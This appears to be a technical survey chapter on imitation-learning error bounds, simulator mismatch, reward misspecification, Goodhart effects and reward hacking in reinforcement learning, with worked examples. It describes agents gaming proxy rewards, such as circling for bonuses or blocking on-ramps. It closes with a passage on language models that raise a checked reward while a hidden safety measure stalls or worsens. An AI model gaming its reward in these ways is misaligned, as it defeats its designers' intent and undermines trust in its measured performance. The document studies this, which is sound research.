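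Foster and colleagues cloned policies for a simulated two-legged walker and for the Atari game BeamRider, at several horizons. With the reward scaled so that horizons were comparable, the regret did not depend on the horizon for the walker, and for BeamRider it fell slightly as the horizon grew.

They also prove that asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on cloning with the logarithmic loss without further assumptions about the available policies. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the kart stopped falling off the track, because Ross and colleagues used a linear steering rule on images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, which could hardly have matched a human driver exactly, and trained it with a different loss. Foster and colleagues expect corrections to help in practice, and say that current theory is too coarse to explain when.

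### Why continuous actions are harder

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. It studies a smooth, deterministic expert controlling systems whose states and actions are continuous, such as positions and forces. These systems are stable in the sense of the previous section, both when left alone and under the expert's control, so the effect of any push dies out exponentially. Even so, in some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic imitator has a larger error in operation than on the expert's recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

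The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and its own expert. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which world the learner is in. Each expert stabilises its own world but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but a poor imitation of either expert. Any policy that imitates well makes the loop unstable in at least one of the worlds, and small errors then multiply at every step.

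Exponential growth is far worse than quadratic growth. When the horizon doubles from 100 to 200 steps, T²ε increases fourfold, while a gap that grows by 5% a step becomes about 130 times larger.

The two results differ in whether they assume that the learner can match the expert closely in total-variation or Hellinger distance. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The Hellinger distance is closely related, and if one of them is small, so is the other. A policy choosing among a few buttons can press the right one 99.9% of the time, which puts it at a total-variation distance of 0.001 from the expert. But if an expert turns the wheel by exactly 12 degrees and the imitator turns it by 12.001, their actions never coincide and the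 distance is 1. Foster and colleagues' reasoning still holds in that case, but it gives no useful limit on the loss. The loss then depends on whether the loop shrinks or magnifies the error of 0.001 degrees.

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several imitators on a simulated version of their difficult system. Ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates each action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, drifted less. Taking random actions or no action gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable when left alone.

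The theorem concerns the worst case. The simulated walker of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, but it showed no growth with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning works well when the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. But if the dynamics are unstable without control, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth.

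### Policies that cannot represent the expert

Realizability often fails in practice. A small network may be unable to reproduce a complicated expert's behavior, or the expert may have used information the policy doesn't receive. A human operator of the office building can look outside and see a thunderstorm coming, while the policy gets only two temperatures and the hour. Theorists call this misspecification of the policy class, which is different from misspecification of the reward.

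Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that this kind of mismatch can make a cloned policy's error depend on the horizon T again. Part of the error comes from having only n recordings, and this part shrinks as n grows and need not depend on T. The rest comes from the mismatch. If the closest available policy is at a squared Hellinger distance m from the expert, cloning with the logarithmic loss can return a policy whose squared distance from the expert is of the order of mT, up to the maximum, however many recordings it has. Their upper bound on the lost reward grows with the square root of this value, so a horizon 100 times longer allows a loss about 10 times larger. If the available policies give zero probability to something the expert does, cloning can fail completely.

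A different estimator avoids the factor of T but takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step must have this factor in some cases. Their example for that broader claim has a mismatch of only 2⁻ᵀ, so it is unclear how much the result matters for real policies. These theoretical results make misspecification a better explanation than scarce data for errors that grow with the horizon, but measurements would have to show how large the effect is in a given system.

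In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study a common cause of such a mismatch in robotics. Engineers often train an expert policy in a simulator, where it has full knowledge of the state, then train a second policy to copy it from camera images alone. If the total reward is at most 1, a copy that keeps track of everything it has seen loses at most twice its uncertainty about the true state, summed over all steps. An uncertainty of 0.00001 at each of 1,000 steps allows a loss of up to 0.02. In simulated walking and running tasks, copying did worse relative to ordinary reinforcement learning as Song and colleagues added more noise to the motors.

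### Chunks of actions in robots

Many robots that learn from demonstrations use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before reading its sensors again. Chunking helped in the simulations of Simchowitz and colleagues, but two studies from 2026 suggest that a popular explanation of why it helps is incomplete. According to that explanation, chunking limits compounding errors because a robot that reads its sensors only once every eight steps makes an eighth as many decisions.

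Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunking mostly compensates for a policy's short memory. Their standard policy receives only the latest two camera frames. A human demonstrator remembers more, and may pause before a delicate step. When the policy copies that pause, two frames don't show how long it has lasted, so the policy may stay paused forever. Committing to a chunk of actions carries it past the pause.

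Zeng and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks, including assembling furniture and inserting a gear. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with action chunks of intermediate length, while those trained on experts that needed no memory did best when they received a new observation after every action. When the researchers added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the scripted expert for furniture assembly, longer chunks again did better.

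They also tested compounding errors directly on the furniture task. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, the best policy executed four actions between observations, which fits the popular explanation. With 200 or more demonstrations, that advantage largely disappeared. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections barely changed the best chunk length. The corrections from the expert with pauses also contained pauses, and the robot kept aligning the table leg without ever inserting it.

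A longer memory worked better. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, a policy that remembered two frames succeeded in 50% of trials when it took a new observation after every two actions and in 75% when it did so after every eight. With eight frames, the rates were 90% and 60%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two best results, 70–97% and 53–89%, overlap considerably. However, a second real task and the simulations showed the same pattern.

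In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured whether an error grows or shrinks after a robot makes it. In 12 simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal changed one action by about as much as the policy's typical prediction error and compared the result with an unchanged run. This is similar to estimating a Lyapunov exponent, but with errors of realistic size and over short periods. Goyal counted an error as growing or shrinking if its fitted rate implied at least a doubling or halving over the period and the direction was statistically clear.

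When the robot kept following its planned actions for 24 steps, errors shrank in at most 5.5% of the tested states in any task. They grew in 3% to 31%, and the rest showed no clear change. Over the first 8 steps, errors grew in 40% to 85% of states, so most of the growth came early and then levelled off. This is less alarming than steady exponential growth.

Letting the policy observe and replan after every step often stopped the error from clearly growing, but it hardly ever made the error shrink. This isn't surprising, because the demonstrations rarely show how to recover. It is also a reason for caution about the uTε bound, where u is the reward lost to a mistake when the *expert* takes over, because a deployed policy has to recover by itself. Goyal introduced only one error per run, so we can't tell from the measurements how the errors of successive chunks combine.

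### When the dynamics differ from the simulator

A policy can also lose reward because the world behaves differently from the simulator it trained in, even if it does exactly what it learned to do. The simulation lemma bounds this loss. Let P be the true transition probabilities and P̂ those of the simulator, and suppose their total-variation distance is at most ε for every state and action. The rewards are the same in both and lie between 0 and 1. Let V(s) and V̂(s) be the expected discounted returns of the same policy from state s in the real world and in the simulator. Both are at most 1/(1 − γ).

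The immediate reward is the same in both, so the two values can differ only in what happens after the first step:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ E[ Σ P(s′)(V(s′) − V̂(s′)) + Σ (P(s′) − P̂(s′)) V̂(s′) ]

Here the sums run over the next states s′, and E averages over the policy's actions. Let Δ be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The first sum is at most Δ in size. The second is at most ε times the range of V̂, so at most ε/(1 − γ). Therefore

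Δ ≤ γΔ + γε/(1 − γ), which gives Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100. This is the quadratic bound in another form, since the effective horizon is 100 steps and 100² × 0.001 = 10. With γ = 0.9, the same mismatch can reduce total reward by at most 0.09 out of 10. With γ = 0.999, the bound is 999 out of 1,000, which is almost uninformative.

The lemma bounds the gap between one policy's performance in the simulator and in the real world. If engineers pick the policy that scores best in the simulator, its real-world regret can be up to twice that bound, because the simulator's scores may be too low for the policy that is best in the real world and too high for the one they chose.

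A simple fault can cause a loss close to the limit. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works and has a 0.001 chance per step of breaking down for good. The simulator leaves out this risk, so the machine's simulated value is 100 while its true value is about 91, a loss of 9.0. If someone repairs the machine ten steps after it breaks down, the loss drops to about 0.9.

### Why typical losses are smaller

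The repaired machine shows one reason why real losses usually stay well below these bounds. The worst case needs a mistake whose effects last until the end, but many systems recover much sooner. For example, a wrong temperature setting in an office matters for an hour or two. The lemma's derivation allows for this because it uses 1/(1 − γ) in place of the range of V̂. If the best and worst states differ in value by 5 instead of 100, the bound for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001 falls from 9.9 to about 0.5.

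The lemma also uses the largest mismatch over all states and actions, although a policy normally visits only a small part of them. And total variation doesn't distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. Suppose the real room ends each step 0.01 degrees warmer than the simulated one, and random influences blur both temperatures with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The total-variation distance is then about 0.04, and for γ = 0.99 the bound on lost reward is nearly 400, even though at most 100 can be lost. The actual loss would be small in any building where the controller can respond to the extra warmth.

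Errors can also cancel. In a loop that neither shrinks nor magnifies them, 1,000 errors of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 10, but if each is equally likely to go either way, the typical total is about 0.3. Cancellation reduces the effect of random noise more than that of a policy's own mistakes, because a deterministic policy repeats the same mistake whenever it returns to the same state, and a policy trained on a wrong reward may err in the same direction at every step.

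## When a small error in the reward function causes a large loss

How much a wrong reward can cost depends on whether the error is small everywhere or only in the situations that somebody has checked.

### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose the proxy reward R̃ differs from the true reward R by at most ε for every state and action. A policy visits the same states whichever reward we score it with, so its two returns differ by at most ε at each step. With discounting, this adds up to at most

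ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let π̃ be the policy with the highest proxy return. The proxy underrates the truly best policy π* by at most ε/(1 − γ) and overrates π̃ by at most the same amount. Since π̃ scores at least as well as π* on the proxy,

regret = J(π*, R) − J(π̃, R) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the policy loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 100. This is far below the simulation lemma's bound of 9.9 for an equally small error in the dynamics, because the reward bound grows only in proportion to the effective horizon. If training stops short of the best proxy return, the bound increases by the shortfall.

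When the reward function is missing a penalty, a tighter limit applies, and the regret can't exceed the difference between the two policies' omitted penalties. In the office building, that difference was 40 units of humidity discomfort a day. The actual regret was lower because the deployed policy saved energy.

### Why a good average is not enough

The bound depends on the reward function's largest error in any state, which engineers rarely know. They usually measure its average error on recorded or typical situations. *Correlated Proxies* reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, which makes a uniform bound useless.

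An average error can hide such states. Suppose one situation makes up 1 in 10,000 of the checked examples, and the proxy overrates it by 10 per step but is right everywhere else. The average error is 0.001, as small as the ε in the example above. If a policy finds a way to stay in that situation, the proxy overstates its return by 1,000 at γ = 0.99. If the examples don't include the situation at all, the error there doesn't affect the average.

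When the examples do cover every state and action, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the rarest case. If that case makes up a fraction p of the examples, its error can be as large as the average error divided by p. With p = 0.0001 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, guaranteeing regret below 1 would require an average error of at most 0.0000005.

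Optimisation makes this worse because it favours actions that the proxy scores too highly. If 1,000 actions are equally good and the proxy's score for each is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the errors average out to about zero, but the highest score is too high by about 3.2.

The same difficulty affects the reward models used to train language models, which are networks that learn to score answers. They are often judged by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy, and that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proved that for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are two reward models with those accuracies where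 training with the first raises the true reward much more slowly than training with the second. This can happen even if the first is more accurate, because its scores for the untrained policy's answers may vary too little to guide training. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are.

### A bonus for going in circles

A robot stands at a point where it can collect a reward of 10, which ends the episode, or set off on a five-step circuit that leads back to the same point. The designers care only about the goal, but they have added a bonus b at the start of each circuit, perhaps to encourage exploration. Circling forever earns

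b(1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + …) = b/(1 − γ⁵)

which beats the goal if b is greater than 10(1 − γ⁵). That threshold is about 0.49 for γ = 0.99, and about 4.1 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.999, a bonus of 0.05 is enough.

At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.48 does no harm to the optimal policy, but raising the bonus to 0.50 makes the optimal policy lose the entire true reward of 10. The robot never does a few laps and then finishes, because if one lap is worth the delay, it faces the same choice when it gets back and goes round again.

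This is consistent with the uniform bound, which allows a loss of up to 100 for ε = 0.5. A bonus of 0.5 every five steps averages 0.1 per step, which adds up to about 10 over an effective horizon of 100 steps, as much as the goal is worth. To avoid a large loss, the average size of a recurring error per step has to be small compared with the goal's value divided by the number of steps in the horizon.

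The protection from a lower discount factor depends on the goal being close, because heavier discounting reduces the value of a distant goal as well as the value of later laps. If the goal is 20 steps away and the circuit starts where the robot is standing, the threshold for γ = 0.9 drops from 4.1 to 0.50, hardly better than the 0.40 for γ = 0.99.

Skalse and colleagues mention a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which the boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

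### Bonuses that cannot create a loop

Designers add bonuses for a good reason. If the only reward comes at the end of a long path, a learner gets no guidance until it first stumbles on the goal. Adding intermediate rewards as hints is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential Φ(s), a number attached to each state, and pays

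γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. The potential can be any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The robot then earns a bonus for approaching the goal and pays for moving away.

To see why this can't reward circling, add up the bonuses with their discounts. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each term γᵗΦ(s_t) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after T steps all that remains is

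γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded. The total is then −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. Suppose the first state of the circuit has a potential of 1 and all others have 0. With γ = 0.99, the robot receives a bonus of 0.99 for entering that state and −1 for leaving it one step later, which discounting reduces to −0.99, so it gains nothing from a visit.

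If an episode can end in several places, the potential has to be zero in all of them. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the robot for finishing in one place rather than another.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that this form is necessary. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal. The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, so the bonus may still change how a policy behaves partway through training. Shaping also doesn't correct mistakes in the original reward, so the office controller would still ignore humidity.

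### A learning failure that looks like reward hacking

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example that is easy to misdiagnose. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Falling into one of two pits ends the episode with a reward of −10, and any other step has a reward of −0.1. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each cell and updates one entry after every step, with a discount factor of 0.95.

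Jueng then changed the reward for the pits from −10 to +5. In all ten training runs, the agent learned to go straight into a pit. It had failed to maximise the reward it was given, although Jueng admits to having first read the result as reward hacking. The best policy for this grid can be computed exactly, and it still goes to the goal. From the starting square, the goal is worth 6.38 and the nearest pit, four steps away, only about 4.0. The agent kept ending its episodes in the pit before it could discover the goal.

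With a pit reward of +20, the agent also went to the pit in all ten runs, but this time the pit was the best choice under the written reward, with a value of 16.86. The pit becomes the best choice once its reward exceeds 7.774. Past that point the error is in the written reward, and better training would only make the agent go to the pit more reliably. Better exploration would solve the problem only when the pit reward is below 7.774.

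Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the pit threshold to about 9.2, because a more distant goal loses less of its value. A higher γ therefore reduces the advantage of a one-off shortcut, whereas in the circuit example it increases the advantage of collecting a recurring bonus.

Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a real building, but engineers can partly test whether training or the reward is at fault. If they know a policy that behaves well, they can compare its proxy reward with the trained policy's. If the well-behaved policy scores higher, training has fallen short. In the office, the deployed policy scored higher, so the reward is at fault.

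### Almost any proxy can mislead

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimise. They call the proxy and the true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order. Otherwise, switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

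The first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning only the bedroom, on 60% of days, earns an average of 0.6 on both, so switching from the kitchen to this policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP, a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. A return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Two such sums with different weights always rank some policies differently if the visit counts can vary freely by small amounts. The result still holds for policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or that are nearly deterministic, because small variations are still possible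 within those sets.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly which differences between reward functions leave the ranking of policies unchanged: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Any other difference changes the order of at least two policies.

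The theorem is strong, but it uses a very strict definition of hackability. A single misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that good behaviour with a low proxy reward matters much less than bad behaviour with a high one. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. An imperfect reward could therefore be adequate for an operator choosing among five tested controllers, though the theorem doesn't establish whether any particular one is.

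### Why the true reward often rises before it falls

A proxy reward can work well for much of training and then start to do damage. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal rule that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation.

In a simplified example, a robot has three hours a day for polishing and dusting. The proxy reward is 2 per hour of polishing and 1 per hour of dusting, but the owner cares only about dusting. Training starts with an idle robot and increases the proxy as steeply as possible, which means adding two hours of polishing for every hour of dusting. Both rewards rise until the day is full, with two hours of polishing and one of dusting. From then on, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing dusting with polishing. It ends up polishing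 for all three hours, with a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of 0.

In an MDP, the discounted visit counts take the place of the hours. The counts that some policy can achieve form a many-sided solid, and the true and proxy rewards are directions in that space. Training moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a side of the solid, then slides along that side. If training starts inside the solid and the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises until training hits the first side. After training turns, the true reward may fall. Actual training algorithms follow this path only roughly.

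This explanation leads to a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy. If the designers are confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they should stop when the proxy gain per unit of change in the visit counts drops below the length of the proxy's reward vector times sin θ. In the cleaning example, the angle is about 63 degrees and the vector has length √5 ≈ 2.24. The gain per unit of change is 2.24 until the day is full and 0.71 afterwards, so any assumed θ above about 18 degrees makes the designers stop at the right moment. A designer who assumed the angle was at most 10 degrees would keep optimizing and lose everything.

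Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small grids, trees and random MDPs, with proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to unrelated. The true reward fell during optimisation in 19.3% of the experiments, and the fall was milder for short-sighted agents. With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule guards against the worst case that the angle allows, and the actual case is usually less severe. Getting a reliable limit on the angle would be the hard part for a deployed system, because it requires an independent way to judge the true reward.

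### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* starts from the observation that people choose proxies with ordinary behaviour in mind, and that the proxies match what they want under that behaviour. It therefore defines acceptable proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy is acceptable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

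*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. For example, if the cleaning robot's base policy cleans each room on a random half of days, the proxy that ignores the kitchen has a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward. Maximising the proxy means cleaning at least two rooms a day, compared with an average of 1.5 under the base policy. Under this definition, no reward hacking occurs, even though the proxy ranks some policies in the wrong order.

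In a traffic simulation, the base policy imitates human drivers, the proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. The proxy and the true reward are correlated when humans drive. A policy optimised for speed makes the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under human driving contains no information about the effect of blocking the ramps.

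The paper's main theorem limits the damage by how far the new policy departs from the base policy. Let Δ be the gain in true reward over the base policy and Δ̃ the gain in proxy reward, both as discounted averages per step. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

Δ/σ ≥ (1/r) [Δ̃/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. For each pair, the new policy's share of visits is squared and divided by the base policy's share, and χ² is the sum of these results minus 1. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.4 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125 standard deviations. But if the new policy spends half its time in a situation that takes up 1 in 10,000 of the base policy's steps, that situation alone adds 2,500 to χ². The proxy gain would then have to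 exceed 30 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain. If the base policy never visits the situation, the theorem doesn't apply.

This suggests penalising departures from the base policy's visits during training. A common alternative, used for language models, penalises departures from its *actions* in each state. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence. The table shows median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

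| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy only | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

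In the glucose simulation, small changes in action compound. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This drift is captured by a penalty on changes in which states the policy visits, but barely affects a penalty on changes in its actions.

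The results are encouraging, with two reservations. First, somebody must set the strength of each penalty, and the table reports the best of several strengths, which is hard to identify without the true reward. The theory suggests a value, but calculating it requires r, and therefore some measurements of the true reward under the base policy. Second, such caution can severely limit performance. In the pandemic results, the penalised policy performed far worse than the one trained on the true reward.

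### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Engineers can try to infer a reward from an expert's behavior instead of writing one themselves, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. To do this, they have to make assumptions about how the expert chooses actions, how the environment responds and how heavily the expert discounts future rewards.

Suppose an operator with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 takes a reward of 3 now over a reward of 10 in 20 steps, because the later reward is worth only 1.2 to them now. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.99 will infer from this choice that the later reward is less than 3.7. A policy trained on the inferred reward with γ = 0.99 will then take the 3, although waiting would be worth 8.2 under the true reward. A wrong model of the dynamics causes a similar error. If a ventilation damper is stuck but the analyst's model assumes that it works, an operator who leaves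 it alone will seem to the analyst to dislike fresh air.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They study three standard models, in which the expert always acts optimally, chooses better actions with higher probability, or balances reward against keeping behaviour random. In all three, assuming the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to an inferred reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward. The second and third models, however, tolerate a wrong assumption about how random the expert is.

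Potential-based shaping explains why the discount factor matters so much. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so a reward inferred from an expert's behaviour may include a shaping term without any sign of it in that behaviour. The term is harmless only at the discount factor it was built for. With a potential of 50 at the start of the circuit and γ = 0.99, entering adds 49.5 to the reward and leaving on the next step subtracts 50, which is discounted to 49.5, so the two cancel. If the same reward is used with γ = 0.9, the 50 is discounted to 45 and each lap has a net gain of 4.5. That is above the threshold of 4.1, so the robot goes round in circles again.

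The theorem requires the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate expect that a slightly wrong discount factor would usually lead to similar policies, but they don't prove it. The circuit example is a reason for caution, because near a threshold a very small change in the reward can change the best policy to one that never reaches the goal.

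## How a wrong reward shows itself as agents optimise it harder

In the circuit example, a slightly larger bonus made the best policy abandon the goal. Training a more capable agent can also lead it to abandon the goal, even if the reward stays the same. A weak agent may never find the behaviour that a wrong reward favours, so the fault stays hidden until a larger network or longer training lets the agent find that behaviour.

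Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to study systematically what happens as agents optimise a wrong reward harder. They trained agents on nine deliberately wrong rewards in four simulated environments, then scored the agents on a true reward that they never received.

In the traffic environment, the policy sets the acceleration of a few cars among others that drive like people, where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the pandemic environment, the policy decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep a city's restrictions, on a scale of five levels. In the glucose environment, the policy sets, every five minutes, the insulin dose of a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

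Pan and colleagues sort the reward errors into three kinds. A misweighted reward covers the right things in the wrong proportions. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. In an error of scope, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. The last two columns of the table show what happened to the true reward as the networks grew.

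| Environment | Proxy reward | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
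| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

One of the four misweighted rewards did harm, compared with three of the four ontological errors. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because an agent still loses some reward when it neglects a badly weighted term and loses none when it neglects a missing one.

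### Four ways to strengthen an agent

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the number of weights in the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. They also tried three other ways of making an agent more capable, each in a single environment.

In Riverraid, when the proxy reward gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. The table lists this proxy as harmless because larger networks did not lower the true reward, so a proxy that seems harmless as networks grow can still do harm with longer training.

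In the traffic environment, each acceleration was rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Making the step finer left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the pandemic environment, testing more of the population at random gave the policy a better picture of the infections. Again the proxy reward hardly changed, while the true reward fell slightly. An operator who watched only the proxy would have missed the drop in true reward in both environments.

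### The car that stops on the ramp

In the traffic simulation described earlier, only the larger networks block the on-ramp when the proxy is average speed. A small network learns to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges and all 20 then drive at 22 metres per second, the average speed is 22. If it stops on the ramp and the others drive at 25 metres per second, the average is 23.75. Stopping raises the proxy reward by 8%, although the stopped car never reaches its destination.

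The change from merging to stopping came abruptly at a certain network size, a kind of jump that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. It may have been abrupt because a car that merges very slowly holds up the traffic behind it and could get less reward than one that merges briskly or stays put. Engineers who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong, and extrapolating from those tests would have misled them. Because such jumps can come without warning, Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for detectors that compare a policy with a trusted one.

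In the pandemic environment, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network did well on everything the proxy covered. The true reward also counted the political cost of restricting people while hospitals still looked quiet. How bad this policy is depends on the size of that cost, which a simulation's designers have to assume.

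### An expensive treatment and a peaceful plane

The glucose case is even more open to dispute. The proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, which a patient with little money might use to judge it. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than it saved. A patient with good insurance might still prefer their treatment and see nothing wrong with the proxy. The glucose proxy in *Correlated Proxies* had the opposite flaw, giving too much weight to cost.

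In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, which normally comes from destroying enemies, but one proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. This mismatch did no harm because skilful flying happened to raise both rewards. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

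### Why a positive correlation gave no protection

These failures would be less worrying if they happened only with absurd proxies, so Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy, once very early in training and once at its highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policy but usually still high. It was negative only for the proxy that replaced commuting time with speed at the merge, so the failures with the other proxies show that a positive correlation is not enough to prevent them.

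The office building shows how this can happen. The better policy scored −95 on the proxy and −100 on the true reward, while the deployed policy scored −85 and −130. Suppose a hot day lowers all four figures by 20 and a mild day raises them by 20. Under either policy, the two rewards are then perfectly correlated from day to day. But replacing the better policy with the deployed one raises the proxy by 10 and lowers the true reward by 30. The correlation comes from the weather, which training can't change, and gives no information about the effect of changing the policy.

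Correlation is still of some use. In the same experiments, the pairs of rewards with very high correlations showed no reward hacking, and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most. But Pan and colleagues don't identify a correlation threshold above which a proxy is safe, and the example suggests that no threshold would hold in general.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

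Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. The check is a proxy for good work. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid environments from earlier reinforcement-learning research for language models. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but performance on a hidden measure of safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

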